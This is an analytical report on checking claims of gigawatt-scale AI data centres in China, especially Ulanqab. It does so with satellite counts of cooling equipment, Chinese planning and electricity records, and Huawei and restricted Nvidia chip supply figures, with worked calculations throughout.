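The Colossus sites in Memphis allow some comparisons with company figures. For the first site, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI calculated a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published expectation of 300 MW. This is a weak test because the range covers almost any plausible size.

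Colossus 2 is a better test because two groups counted its chillers and reached similar estimates of their capacity. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025 and estimated roughly 200 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 on 8 September and also estimated 200 MW. Both estimates imply about 1.7 MW per chiller. At that rate, a site with a gigawatt of IT power would need roughly 600 such chillers, and somewhat more to cover the overhead.

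By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists the site at 946 MW, based mainly on a securities filing by the owner, SpaceX. The filing gives at least 830 MW of "compute power" in total. Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for networking and other equipment. If SpaceX meant all IT power, the figure would be 830 MW. The cooling estimate is within about 10% of both figures, so it supports the site's approximate power capacity but can't show which meaning SpaceX intended.

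Cooling evidence has cast doubt on a claim of gigawatt capacity in the United States. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at the site. The claimed capacity was nearly three times that figure, a larger gap than the factor of two that Epoch AI allows for. But the estimate had more than doubled by June, so an analyst would need a recent image to make the same objection to a Chinese site.

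### Mistaking dry coolers for cooling towers

The largest error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying the equipment. When it applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water.

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. They are slightly larger than the fans on Google's towers in Omaha, and they cool hot water from the building in a closed loop. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computing sites, calls them dry coolers and says over 90% of the facility uses dry cooling.

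Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the running part of the site at 369 MW of IT power in July 2026. If that figure covers the same building and all 172 fans, each fan serves about 2.1 MW of IT power, whereas 1.5 GW would have required 8.7 MW per fan. The 1.5 GW estimate would therefore be about four times too high, far outside the normal error range. The evidence Epoch AI lists for its current Fairwater estimate includes company disclosures and regulatory filings but not the cooling model.

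Epoch AI caught the error because the result looked too large for the building. This check may become less useful as companies fit more power into each building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for a campus of four buildings, but warned that the estimate was more speculative than usual. An analyst used to figures like that might not question 1 GW for a single Chinese building.

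Epoch AI treats the standard Amazon buildings without visible fans as outside the model's scope because there is nothing on them to measure. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

### How far the American tests apply to China

The relation between a fan and the heat it removes may differ between China and the United States, even though an analyst can count fans as easily in Ulanqab as in Memphis. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of the cooling products in its regression are Chinese, and the detailed tests it describes come from American sites. The Federation of American Scientists warns that fans and chillers may look different across companies and countries.

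There are also more ways to check a power estimate for an American site. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, including reports of the site's capacity and estimates from cooling equipment and chips. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For Bayin, it lists satellite images, the cooling model, and the availability and efficiency of chips. Chip availability and efficiency help in estimating how many chips the power could support, but they are little help in checking the power estimate itself. If Epoch AI has the wrong capacity for Bayin's chillers, there may be no filing or company figure to correct it with.

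There is even less evidence in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, which covers a data centre in Hebei province, next to Inner Mongolia. The entry estimates IT power at 169 MW, partly by using the cooling model, but lists the cooling type as "Unknown", although its timeline mentions chillers. Epoch AI's error at Fairwater was also about the type of cooling.

A single Chinese site with a known cooling capacity would be a useful test. The first phase of Envision's Galaxy campus, with a stated size of 120 MW, would work if Envision also disclosed the make and number of its cooling units. Analysts could then estimate the cooling capacity from an image before checking it against the disclosed equipment.

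### Cooling without central chillers in Inner Mongolia

Chiller-free cooling like Galaxy's is common in Inner Mongolia, according to Tan and colleagues. Galaxy's liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. Data centres in northern China have used this design at scale for years. Most American sites keep a chiller for air-cooled equipment, even though Nvidia says its Vera Rubin servers can run on 45°C water without a chiller.

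Ulanqab's climate makes it easier to cool servers without chillers. Heat flows from warm water to cooler air without refrigeration, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives the city's average temperature as 4.3°C. The dry air also helps water evaporate. A site without chillers must still release the same server heat outdoors, using cooling towers, dry coolers or similar equipment, so its fans should be visible unless the building hides them, as Amazon's does.

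With this design, an analyst who looks only for chillers would greatly underestimate the power, while one who mistakes dry coolers for cooling towers could repeat the Fairwater mistake and make an estimate several times too high.

Smaller errors remain even if the analyst identifies the equipment correctly. The heat that a dry cooler can remove is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the air. With water at 45°C, the difference is 10°C on a 35°C day and 20°C on a 25°C day, so the same unit can remove about twice as much heat on the cooler day. A capacity rating for a hot climate would be too low for a cool one. But correcting it with the yearly average of 4.3°C would overstate how much heat the unit can remove on the hottest summer afternoons, when the servers also have to run.

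Altitude has the opposite effect. Ulanqab is about 1,500 metres up, where the air is roughly 14% less dense than at sea level. A fan turning at the same speed moves less air by weight and so removes less heat. If the analyst uses uncorrected sea-level ratings, the estimate will be too high.

Removing the chillers also frees some of the cooling towers' capacity for servers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that a typical water-cooled chiller removes about seven units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. That electricity also becomes heat, so the towers have to release about 14% more heat than the chiller takes from the building. If a site has no chillers, a model that assumes them would underestimate IT power by up to about an eighth.

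Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 could overestimate facility power at a site without chillers, where peak PUE might be nearer 1.2. With 100 MW of IT power, the whole site would then use 120 MW instead of 140 MW.

On balance, the design probably makes estimates of IT power somewhat too low when the analyst knows what the equipment is. This bias should be small compared with the fourfold error at Fairwater, and it doesn't apply to every site in the region. Bayin has visible chillers and Huawei's Horinger campus has cooling towers, so each needs its own calculation.

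### Spare and idle units

Operators install more cooling than they need so that servers can keep running when a unit fails. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say indoor cooling units are typically arranged as N+1 or N+2, where N is the number of units needed for the full load and the rest are spares. If outdoor equipment follows the same pattern, counting every unit overstates usable capacity by an amount that depends on the size of the group. The excess is 17% for seven towers with one spare (7 ÷ 6) and 10% for 22 chillers with two spares (22 ÷ 20).

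Epoch AI's formulas have no separate term for spare cooling equipment. Because Epoch AI tuned the model on real sites, its estimates may already allow for the usual number of spares at those sites. Chinese operators may install more or fewer, which would make that allowance wrong. Images can't show how many chillers are spares because a spare looks the same as any other chiller.

Companies also install cooling for servers they haven't bought yet. Epoch AI's data, which Globaïa republishes, include a building in Melbourne with 53 chillers. Epoch AI considers these more than enough for the 18,400 chips announced, and lists only the disclosed load of 41 MW. If nobody had disclosed the number of chips at a Chinese site, an analyst would probably have to estimate power from the full cooling capacity, which would give a higher figure. The difference could be large because chips are scarce in China.

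Snow occasionally shows which units are idle. In late December 2025, Epoch AI saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two buildings at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it. The idle chillers might have been spares, the servers might not have arrived, or the weather might have been cold enough to need fewer chillers. Epoch AI counted only three buildings as running then, totalling 85 MW. Its estimate rose to 169 MW on 3 January 2026, when Epoch AI expected work on the other three to be finished, but it had no newer high-resolution image to confirm this.

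## What do Chinese electricity and planning records show?

Electricity records can show how much power a data centre has used, whereas cooling equipment indicates how much it could use. But China's public electricity records usually cover a whole city or province. Most records of individual sites date from before construction and describe in fair detail what the developer intends to build.

### What each record proves

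Developers in China deal with several authorities as a project advances, and each asks for different information. The table gives the Chinese search terms because most of the documents exist only in Chinese.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-project filing (备案) | Developer, address, planned investment and size | Whether anyone has started building |
| Energy-conservation review (节能审查) | Expected yearly electricity use and efficiency | Actual use |
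| Environmental assessment (环评) | Backup generators, fuel and noise, where the rules require them | IT power |
| Procurement tender (招标) | Equipment that a buyer wants | Whether it arrived |
| Substation or power-line approval | Voltage and transformer capacity | How much of it the site will use |
| Completion filing (竣工验收备案) | A finished building | Whether it has servers |
| Approval for direct green power (绿电直连) | Capacity of the attached wind, solar and batteries | The site's total load |
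| Landlord's stock-exchange filing | Orders and capacity, often for the whole company | Load at a particular site |
| Local electricity statistics | Electricity used | Which sites used it |

An investment filing mainly notifies the authorities of a project, so it is among the weakest of these records. *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in April 2026 Alibaba amended its filing for an extension to "Building P" at its Ulanqab data centre, with a total investment of 2.45 billion yuan (about $360 million).

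That sum is hard to convert into megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $12 billion for construction and the rest for servers and networks. At those rates, Alibaba's 2.45 billion yuan would buy about 9 MW with servers and networks included, or 30 MW without them. Chinese construction may be much cheaper. GDS, one of the US-listed landlords, signed an agreement with Ulanqab in June 2026 to invest over 30 billion yuan in a gigawatt-scale campus over five years. If that investment covers the full gigawatt, Alibaba's sum would pay for about 80 MW at the same rate. An analyst who knows only the amount invested could therefore be wrong about capacity by a factor of eight or nine.

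Authorities do collect energy data on individual sites once they are running. For example, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders energy inspections under a national programme. It treats computing facilities as a key industry alongside steel, oil refining and cement, and applies energy limits to any facility with more than 800 standard racks. A standard rack, a unit in Chinese statistics, normally stands for 2.5 kW, so the threshold is about 2 MW, or 1/500 the size of a gigawatt campus.

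The notice's annexes list the facilities due for inspection. A listing is good evidence that a facility exists and is large enough to matter, even if the list doesn't give its electricity use. Ulanqab is outside Shanghai's jurisdiction, but because the programme is national, inspectors in Inner Mongolia probably have similar information about the largest sites there.

A completion filing, such as the one for Building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus, is narrower but more definite.

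Occasionally a company's electricity bill becomes public, which is much more useful. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* takes one from a promotional release by Hohhot's city media centre. China Mobile's computing centre in the city paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, and the release gives the local price as about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The average load follows (own calculation):

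- 290 million yuan ÷ 0.36 yuan = 806 million kWh
- 806 million kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 92 MW

If the company paid only 0.30 yuan, the answer would be 110 MW. Either way, the centre averaged roughly a tenth of a gigawatt.

### American permits list the generators

In the United States, analysts can often estimate a data centre's planned power from its air-quality permit. Data centres normally need this permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. According to Epoch AI, the permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. For example, 120 generators of 3 MW each would provide 360 MW of backup power.

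Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at peak power. In that case, 360 MW of generators would suggest about 360 MW of facility power, or a little less if some of the generators are spares. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Training can stop and restart, so an operator may decide not to buy enough generators to keep every chip running. A permit can also become outdated when plans change.

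American permit applications often also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Many local governments put the applications in online databases. Other documents, such as tax agreements, are also public. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new electricity loads, many of them large data centres.

Permits are harder to find abroad, where publication rules vary even more than they do between American counties. A Chinese environmental assessment might list generators, but Epoch AI cites no such assessment for VNET's Bayin campus. Analysts can count the generators there from above, but they would have to guess the capacity of each one, which an American permit would have included.

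### Numbers that are not data-centre load

Several figures in planning records are easily mistaken for a data centre's power. Transformer capacity is one, because its unit, the megavolt-ampere (MVA), resembles the megawatt. This capacity is the product of the voltage and current that a transformer can carry. Multiplying it by the power factor, often around 0.95 for a large modern site, gives megawatts.

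Spare transformers usually make more difference than the power factor. Suppose an approval describes a substation with four transformers of 240 MVA each, and the operator wants half of them as backup:

- total rating: 4 × 240 = 960 MVA
- if all four could run fully loaded: 960 × 0.95 = 912 MW
- with two held in reserve: 480 × 0.95 = 456 MW
- IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 456 ÷ 1.4 = 326 MW

A report could wrongly describe this as a gigawatt data centre. The true figure might be even lower if the substation also supplied neighbouring sites.

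Wind and solar capacity causes similar confusion. A plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum output in ideal conditions, and its average output is much lower. Centrin Data's 300 MW plant in Ulanqab should supply an average of 97 MW to the company's data centre. At that ratio, a developer would need about 3.1 GW of wind and solar capacity to supply an average of 1 GW. An article could therefore mention 3 GW of new power plants for a data centre that uses an average of 1 GW.

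Using the 97 MW figure could also underestimate the load of Centrin's base, because the base draws on the public grid as well, according to Zhang. The project's 45 MW of batteries add nothing to the total over a year, because they only store electricity from other sources.

Contracted power is the amount a customer has reserved or agreed to take. A tenant may reserve a whole building and install servers over several years. GDS's agreement with Ulanqab has a five-year investment plan, so in 2026 it can't be evidence that a gigawatt is in use.

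Rack counts are ambiguous because a rack can be either a physical cabinet or a 2.5 kW accounting unit. World Construction Network lists a planned computing centre in Ulanqab with 22,000 new racks and 97,000 square metres of data rooms, due by the end of 2027. The racks would total 55 MW if they were accounting units, or 2.2 GW if they were physical cabinets drawing 100 kW each. The floor area works out to 4.4 square metres per rack, which is consistent with physical cabinets but isn't enough to determine how much power each one would draw.

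### How much electricity Ulanqab's data centres use

The best public check on claims about Ulanqab is the city's own electricity use. Caixin Global, citing the local statistics bureau, reports that internet data services there used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% from a year earlier. January to June had 181 days, or 4,344 hours. The average loads are therefore as follows (own calculation):

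- first half of 2026: 4,000 GWh ÷ 4,344 h = 0.921 GW, or about 920 MW
- first half of 2025: 4,000 GWh ÷ 1.852 = 2,160 GWh
- 2,160 GWh ÷ 4,344 h = 0.497 GW, or about 500 MW

All the data centres in the category, AI or otherwise, together averaged slightly less than a gigawatt. Their capacity was higher. Using Epoch AI's estimate that data centres average 60–80% of capacity:

- at 80%: 920 MW ÷ 0.8 = 1,150 MW of facility power
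- at 60%: 920 MW ÷ 0.6 = 1,533 MW of facility power

Dividing the low figure by a peak PUE of 1.4 and the high figure by 1.2 gives roughly 0.8 to 1.3 GW of IT power. The city's data centres were gigawatt-scale in total in early 2026.

It is very unlikely that any single site in the city was running at gigawatt scale. A site with 1 GW of facility power would have used 2.6 to 3.5 billion kWh over the six months, or 65–87% of the total for the city's data centres. A site with 1 GW of IT power would have used 3.1 to 4.9 billion kWh, which is most of that total or more than all of it. Caixin Global also reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centres. If its share of the electricity was similar, only about 2 billion kWh remained for everyone else, too little for another company to run a gigawatt site normally.

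The figure also provides a rough check on satellite estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of 221 MW of IT power at Bayin corresponds to about 309 MW of facility power. The campus would then draw an average of 186 to 248 MW, or 20–27% of the city's load, which is plausible for one of its largest campuses. Epoch AI once overestimated Fairwater's capacity by a factor of four. If it had underestimated Bayin's by the same factor, the campus alone would have used at least 80% of the city's electricity. An error that large is very unlikely if the campus was running normally, although the statistics can't confirm the 221 MW estimate.

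The calculation is much weaker evidence against claims about capacity that isn't in heavy use. If a company had finished buildings for a gigawatt of capacity but filled only a few of them with servers, the city's electricity use would hardly have changed. The January to June figure also doesn't cover sites that opened later, such as Envision's Galaxy campus.

The average also hides growth within the six months. If use rose steadily at 85.2% a year, the load would have been about 17% above the average by the end of June:

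- 920 MW × 1.852^0.25 = about 1,070 MW

It may be well above that now. Monthly figures would be better, because a half-year total smooths out the jump that a large new site should cause.

The statistics for internet data services cover ordinary storage and websites as well as AI, which leaves some uncertainty about how much of the electricity AI uses. Local authorities report that AI makes up more than 90% of the city's computing capacity, but it may use a smaller share of the electricity. AI chips perform many more calculations per watt than ordinary processors, so older servers can use a substantial share of the power while adding very little to computing capacity.

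The category could also miss some AI computing, because a company whose main business is something else might appear under another industry. It is unclear whether the bureau counts electricity from private wind and solar lines. If it left out Centrin's plant, adding it back would raise the city's average by up to 97 MW, or about 11%. Hiding a gigawatt site would take several omissions of that size.

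Ulanqab's total looks plausible against the national figure. SMM's *China's charging services power consumption jumps 56.9%* (2026), citing the National Energy Administration, reports that internet data services across China used 49.4 billion kWh in the same period, up 44%. Ulanqab accounted for 8% of that. Internet data services made up about 1% of the country's total electricity use, which was nearly 5.1 trillion kWh according to the Hunan provincial government's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026).

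### Planned and running capacity in Inner Mongolia

The data-centre capacity planned for Ulanqab is roughly ten times what is running. Huxiu reports that by the end of June 2026, 68 companies had signed 89 data-centre projects there, with a planned total of over 10 GW of IT power and more than five million standard racks. At 2.5 kW each, five million racks would come to 12.5 GW. The electricity calculation implies that 0.8 to 1.3 GW of IT power is running, which is 8–13% of 10 GW or 6–10% of 12.5 GW.

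Authorities in the city's high-tech zone listed 460,000 racks as operating in October. If these were physical cabinets drawing 10 kW each, they would need 4.6 GW, five times the city's average load of 920 MW in the first half of the year. That load works out to 2 kW per rack, or 3 kW if it had grown by half by October. The officials were therefore almost certainly counting standard racks of 2.5 kW, which would put operating capacity at about 1.15 GW, close to the capacity inferred from electricity use. The operating racks are about 9% of the five million signed.

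Investment figures for the whole region show a similar proportion. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), an analysis of a vice-premier's visit in May, reports that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing infrastructure. Projects already in operation account for 7.46% of that total, or about 54.5 billion yuan. Trivium infers that the region plans to expand more than tenfold.

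That inference needs some caution because buildings planned for 2028 may hold more expensive chips than those running today, so thirteen times the investment might buy less than thirteen times the capacity. The percentage also seems to leave out projects under construction, some of which could be nearly finished. I would still take the inference seriously, since electricity use and rack counts give about the same answer for Ulanqab. But nearly all the underlying numbers come from local officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

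The plans are also growing fast. Ulanqab had 84 projects worth more than 500 billion yuan at the end of 2025, and its high-tech zone alone had 109 worth more than 700 billion by October 2026. That is almost as much as the May plan for all of Inner Mongolia. In August the region signed another 12 projects worth 186.46 billion yuan at a single conference, according to The Next Web. This is more than three times the value of everything Trivium counted as operating. Some of that money is for factories that make computing and electrical equipment.

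Running capacity has also grown, though more slowly than the announcements might suggest. According to official figures, Ulanqab's capacity rose from 165,000 petaflops at the end of June to 172,000 in August and 190,000 in October, an increase of 15% in about four months. Xinhua reports that Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years. At that rate, a tenfold expansion would take a little over three years, if the region could obtain enough chips.

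The central government has repeatedly told local officials not to overbuild low-quality data centres, and Trivium asks whether such large regional plans conflict with those orders. If Beijing enforces the orders strictly, many signed projects may never start construction. A signed project in Ulanqab is therefore weak evidence of a future data centre unless there is also cleared land or an equipment order.

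### A grid owned by the regional government

The public grid in Ulanqab belongs to Inner Mongolia Power, a company owned by the regional government, and not to State Grid, which supplies most of China. Inner Mongolia Power's network covers eight cities and leagues (a league is a local unit similar to a prefecture) in the centre and west of the region, including Ulanqab, Hohhot, Baotou and Ordos. State Grid supplies the east. Inner Mongolia Power serves more than 14 million people, according to Huxiu.

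State Grid's project notices and tenders won't normally include a substation built by Inner Mongolia Power in Ulanqab, so its absence from those records is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The search has to cover the regional company and the regional authorities that approve its lines. This is easier in one respect, because a single company connects most of the sites in this report that have known locations.

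That company should know the metered load of every large customer on its network, which would settle most questions about how much capacity is running. But it belongs to the same government that is trying to attract data-centre investors, and that government has little reason to publish a figure showing that a celebrated campus is mostly idle. Customers may also not want competitors to know how many chips they are running.

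Direct green power makes the records even harder to use. Under this arrangement, a wind or solar farm supplies one customer over its own line, so the electricity doesn't pass through a public substation. An analyst who adds up only the nearby public substations will therefore underestimate the site's supply. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the arrangement as a significant change in China's latest five-year plan, which treats computing as an electricity load that planners should connect to clean energy. The previous plan didn't mention direct green power.

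Private lines are visible in satellite images. Centrin's runs for 16 km, and the Hohhot release describes another of 41 km. An analyst could follow the pylons from a data centre to its wind farm, then look for the wind farm's approval. The approval would give the wind farm's nameplate capacity, an upper limit on what the line delivers.

Huxiu argues that grid ownership is the main reason for the boom in the west of the region. A direct line deprives the grid company of transmission fees. The regional government can accept that loss because it also benefits from the new investment, whereas a city in State Grid's territory can't make that decision alone. Huxiu puts the saving at 0.07 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or nearly 500 million yuan a year for a 1 GW site running at 80% of capacity.

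The distribution of projects fits this explanation. Of 42 new AI computing projects in Inner Mongolia in the first half of 2026, Ulanqab had 20, Hohhot and Horinger had 12, and Baotou had five. Huxiu points out that Chifeng, in the east, is closer to Beijing and has similar wind, sun and cold weather, yet attracted little of this investment. But the west also has Horinger, a designated national cluster, and Ulanqab, which has had data centres since 2016 and has two fibre-optic routes to Beijing. Those advantages could explain much of the difference even if the grid played no part.

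### The chips named in Xinjiang's plans

The best-known investigation based on Chinese planning records, Bloomberg's *China Wants 115,000 Nvidia Chips to Power Data Centers in the Desert*, concerns chips. Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins, Colum Murphy and other reporters published it on 8 July 2025, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* (2025). They examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, two remote regions with plenty of land, sun and wind.

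Local governments there approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that all the companies involved named Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips in their investment plans. The United States had restricted sales of both chips to China. The projects called for more than 115,000 of these chips in total, but the documents didn't explain where the chips would come from.

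The filings gave specific quantities. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a project by the energy company Nyocor for 625 servers with eight H100s each, or 5,000 chips, starting with 250 servers. Bloomberg estimated that all 39 projects would need more than 14,000 servers, worth billions of dollars on the black market. About 70% of the computing capacity was planned for one compound in Yiwu, a county in eastern Xinjiang.

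RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* instead connects the compound with a computing centre that Xinjiang's government had announced for Urumqi, the regional capital. The other accounts place the compound in Yiwu, where Bloomberg found the construction site. Urumqi is therefore probably a mistake, which is easy to make when a government has announced several similar projects.

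Even the full plan would have been far from a gigawatt. An H100 uses 700 watts. Applying the ratios from Epoch AI's breakdown of a newer Nvidia server (own calculation):

- chips: 115,000 × 700 W = 80.5 MW
- IT power: 80.5 MW × 1.53 × 1.14 = 140 MW
- facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 140 MW × 1.4 = 197 MW

The compound in Yiwu would have had about 98 MW of IT power, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Bayin today. The ratios for H100 servers differ, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion.

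Bloomberg's visit to Yiwu confirmed that construction was under way at a site in the Gobi Desert, on the edge of the county, with a large solar power tower in the area. Eight operators ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled at short notice, according to the extracts in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*. An employee of a large investor in Yiwu said that Chinese AI companies including DeepSeek had shown interest, and that the investing firm planned to put in about 5 billion yuan in 2025 and 2026.

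By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to provide AI computing. For the remaining projects, up to 32, the main evidence was an approval. The summary of Bloomberg's own podcast, *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), describes dozens of data centres rising from the desert, which overstates the progress unless it includes older sites.

To find out whether the chips could exist, Bloomberg interviewed more than a dozen people who knew about American smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market. None had heard of the plan to gather so many chips in Xinjiang. *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025) reports that they believed some banned chips were in China but doubted that any network could supply more than 100,000. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had around 25,000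 banned Nvidia chips, which would use about 30 MW of IT power by the same calculation as above. Nvidia said that building data centres from smuggled older chips made no technical or commercial sense, and that it provided no support for restricted products.

The officials' estimate was uncertain because smugglers try to avoid detection. Nvidia had an interest in denying that its chips were reaching China. But Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had obtained the 115,000 chips or could do so. Asia Business Daily also reported this, but under a headline saying that China had secured them.

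The investigation got about as much from planning records as anyone reasonably could. The documents showed that companies had told officials they wanted particular chips, and the visit showed that construction was under way, but neither could show that any H100s had arrived.

### Records of chips that did arrive

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found over 23 billion yuan of projects and equipment agreements built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). This total can't be converted into a number of chips in use, because it combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations, and includes buildings and power systems. Thousands of Nvidia chips were due at one site in Gansu province by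 the end of the year, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they had arrived.

Loan documents are better evidence because a lender wants to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes filings that Bloomberg found for a data centre in Shanghai. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered equipment there as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. A serial number in the filings identified an Nvidia GB300 rack, which contains 72 Blackwell chips. Exporters have always needed an American licence to ship these chips to China.

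A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Both records concern installed equipment, so they are much stronger evidence than the Xinjiang approvals that restricted chips reached a Chinese data centre. But the amount of equipment is far too small to support a claim about a gigawatt of IT power, which would need about 10,000 racks at about 100 kW each.

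Counts from public documents can also be too low. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for evidence of diverted chips and counted only chips explicitly named in the available documents and trade data. It concludes that its count is almost certainly too low. A similar count would miss chips at a Chinese site if the owner bought servers privately or left the chip model out of the tender, so the lack of a public purchase record isn't good evidence that a building is empty.

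## How many chips would a gigawatt need, and do they exist?

A site with a gigawatt of facility power would need about half a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main advanced AI chip made by a Chinese company. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had probably sold enough to fill one such site, but not two. Chip supply is therefore a strong check on claims that data centres are full of chips, though it can't be used to check claims about a building that is still empty.

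### Converting power into chips

When Epoch AI knows a site's IT power but not its number of chips, it uses this formula:

- chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power that one AI chip is specified to draw. Server overhead covers the rest of the server (1.53 for Nvidia's GB200), and IT overhead covers network switches and management machines (1.14). Epoch AI uses the same IT overhead for every type of chip. For Nvidia chips, it calculates server overhead from data sheets, but for other makers' chips it uses the GB200's combined overhead of 1.74.

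The overhead figure of 1.74 may be too low for Huawei. Huawei links more chips together than Nvidia does and relies more on optical connections, which use more power. If Huawei's overhead were 2.0, the same building would hold 13% fewer chips than the formula predicts (1.74 ÷ 2.0 = 0.87).

### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count says little about computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), using the Nvidia H100 as the unit:

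- H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

The last number is the H100's peak speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but its figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves the figure because, as far as it knows, most training of leading models doesn't use the shortcut. It estimates a total of 213 million trillion operations a second for VNET's Bayin campus, or about 108,000 H100e.

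The 910C's rating is slightly uncertain. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for its database of chip sales, so it doubles the 16-bit speed to get 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. That makes a 910C worth 0.76 to 0.81 H100e, and Cottier and Bye use 0.76.

Huawei's newer 950DT is rated lower, at about 0.5 H100e. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans, the company probably made the silicon smaller so that it would lose fewer chips to manufacturing defects. A site that switches to the newer chip could therefore report more chips but less computing power.

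### A gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs

The power needed per 910C can be worked out from Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and H100e at Bayin (own calculation):

- 910Cs at Bayin: 108,000 ÷ 0.76 = 142,000
- IT power per 910C: 221 MW ÷ 142,000 = about 1.55 kW
- IT power of a site with 1 GW of facility power: 714 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 833 MW at 1.2
- 910Cs needed: 714 MW ÷ 1.55 kW = 461,000, or 833 MW ÷ 1.55 kW = 537,000
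- computing power: 461,000 × 0.76 = 350,000 H100e, or 537,000 × 0.76 = 408,000 H100e

Cottier and Bye's chip count for Huawei's Horinger campus gives a similar 1.5 kW per chip. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI derived both chip counts from estimated power. Nobody has published a meter reading and a chip count for the same Chinese site.

Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. One full site would need 51–59% of them, or 71% (645,000 chips) if the claim meant a gigawatt of IT power.

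Of those chips, 142,000 are already at Bayin and about 105,000 are at Horinger, which leaves 660,000. A gigawatt site would need 70–81% of the remainder, so its owner would have had to buy most of the 910Cs left in the country while Huawei's other customers were also short of chips.

The supply has grown a little since March. Epoch AI's sales database puts 910C sales at about 650,000 by the end of 2025, and its study of Huawei projects another 430,000 in 2026. That would bring the total to about 1.08 million by the end of 2026, still barely enough for two full sites if no chips went to anyone else. These figures don't quite match the 907,000. Either Huawei sold 60% of its 2026 supply in the first three months, or Epoch AI has raised its estimate for earlier years.

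### Why peak speed overstates useful work

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait, but AI chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from their own memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory can supply data, and Epoch AI puts the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 at almost double the 910C's. How much this matters depends on the job. Nvidia's H20, a chip it weakened to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e but has unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions.

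Chips also spend time waiting for one another, because the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model must keep exchanging results. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that they can all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192, but messages between distant chips will have to pass through shared links that can become congested, according to Epoch AI's study. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much congestion slows the system down.

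Software also makes a difference, because Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Failures also reduce output. Large systems have more switches and optical parts that can break, and a single fault can force a training run to restart from the last saved copy. Supply totals don't show these losses, and ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract burned-out chips.

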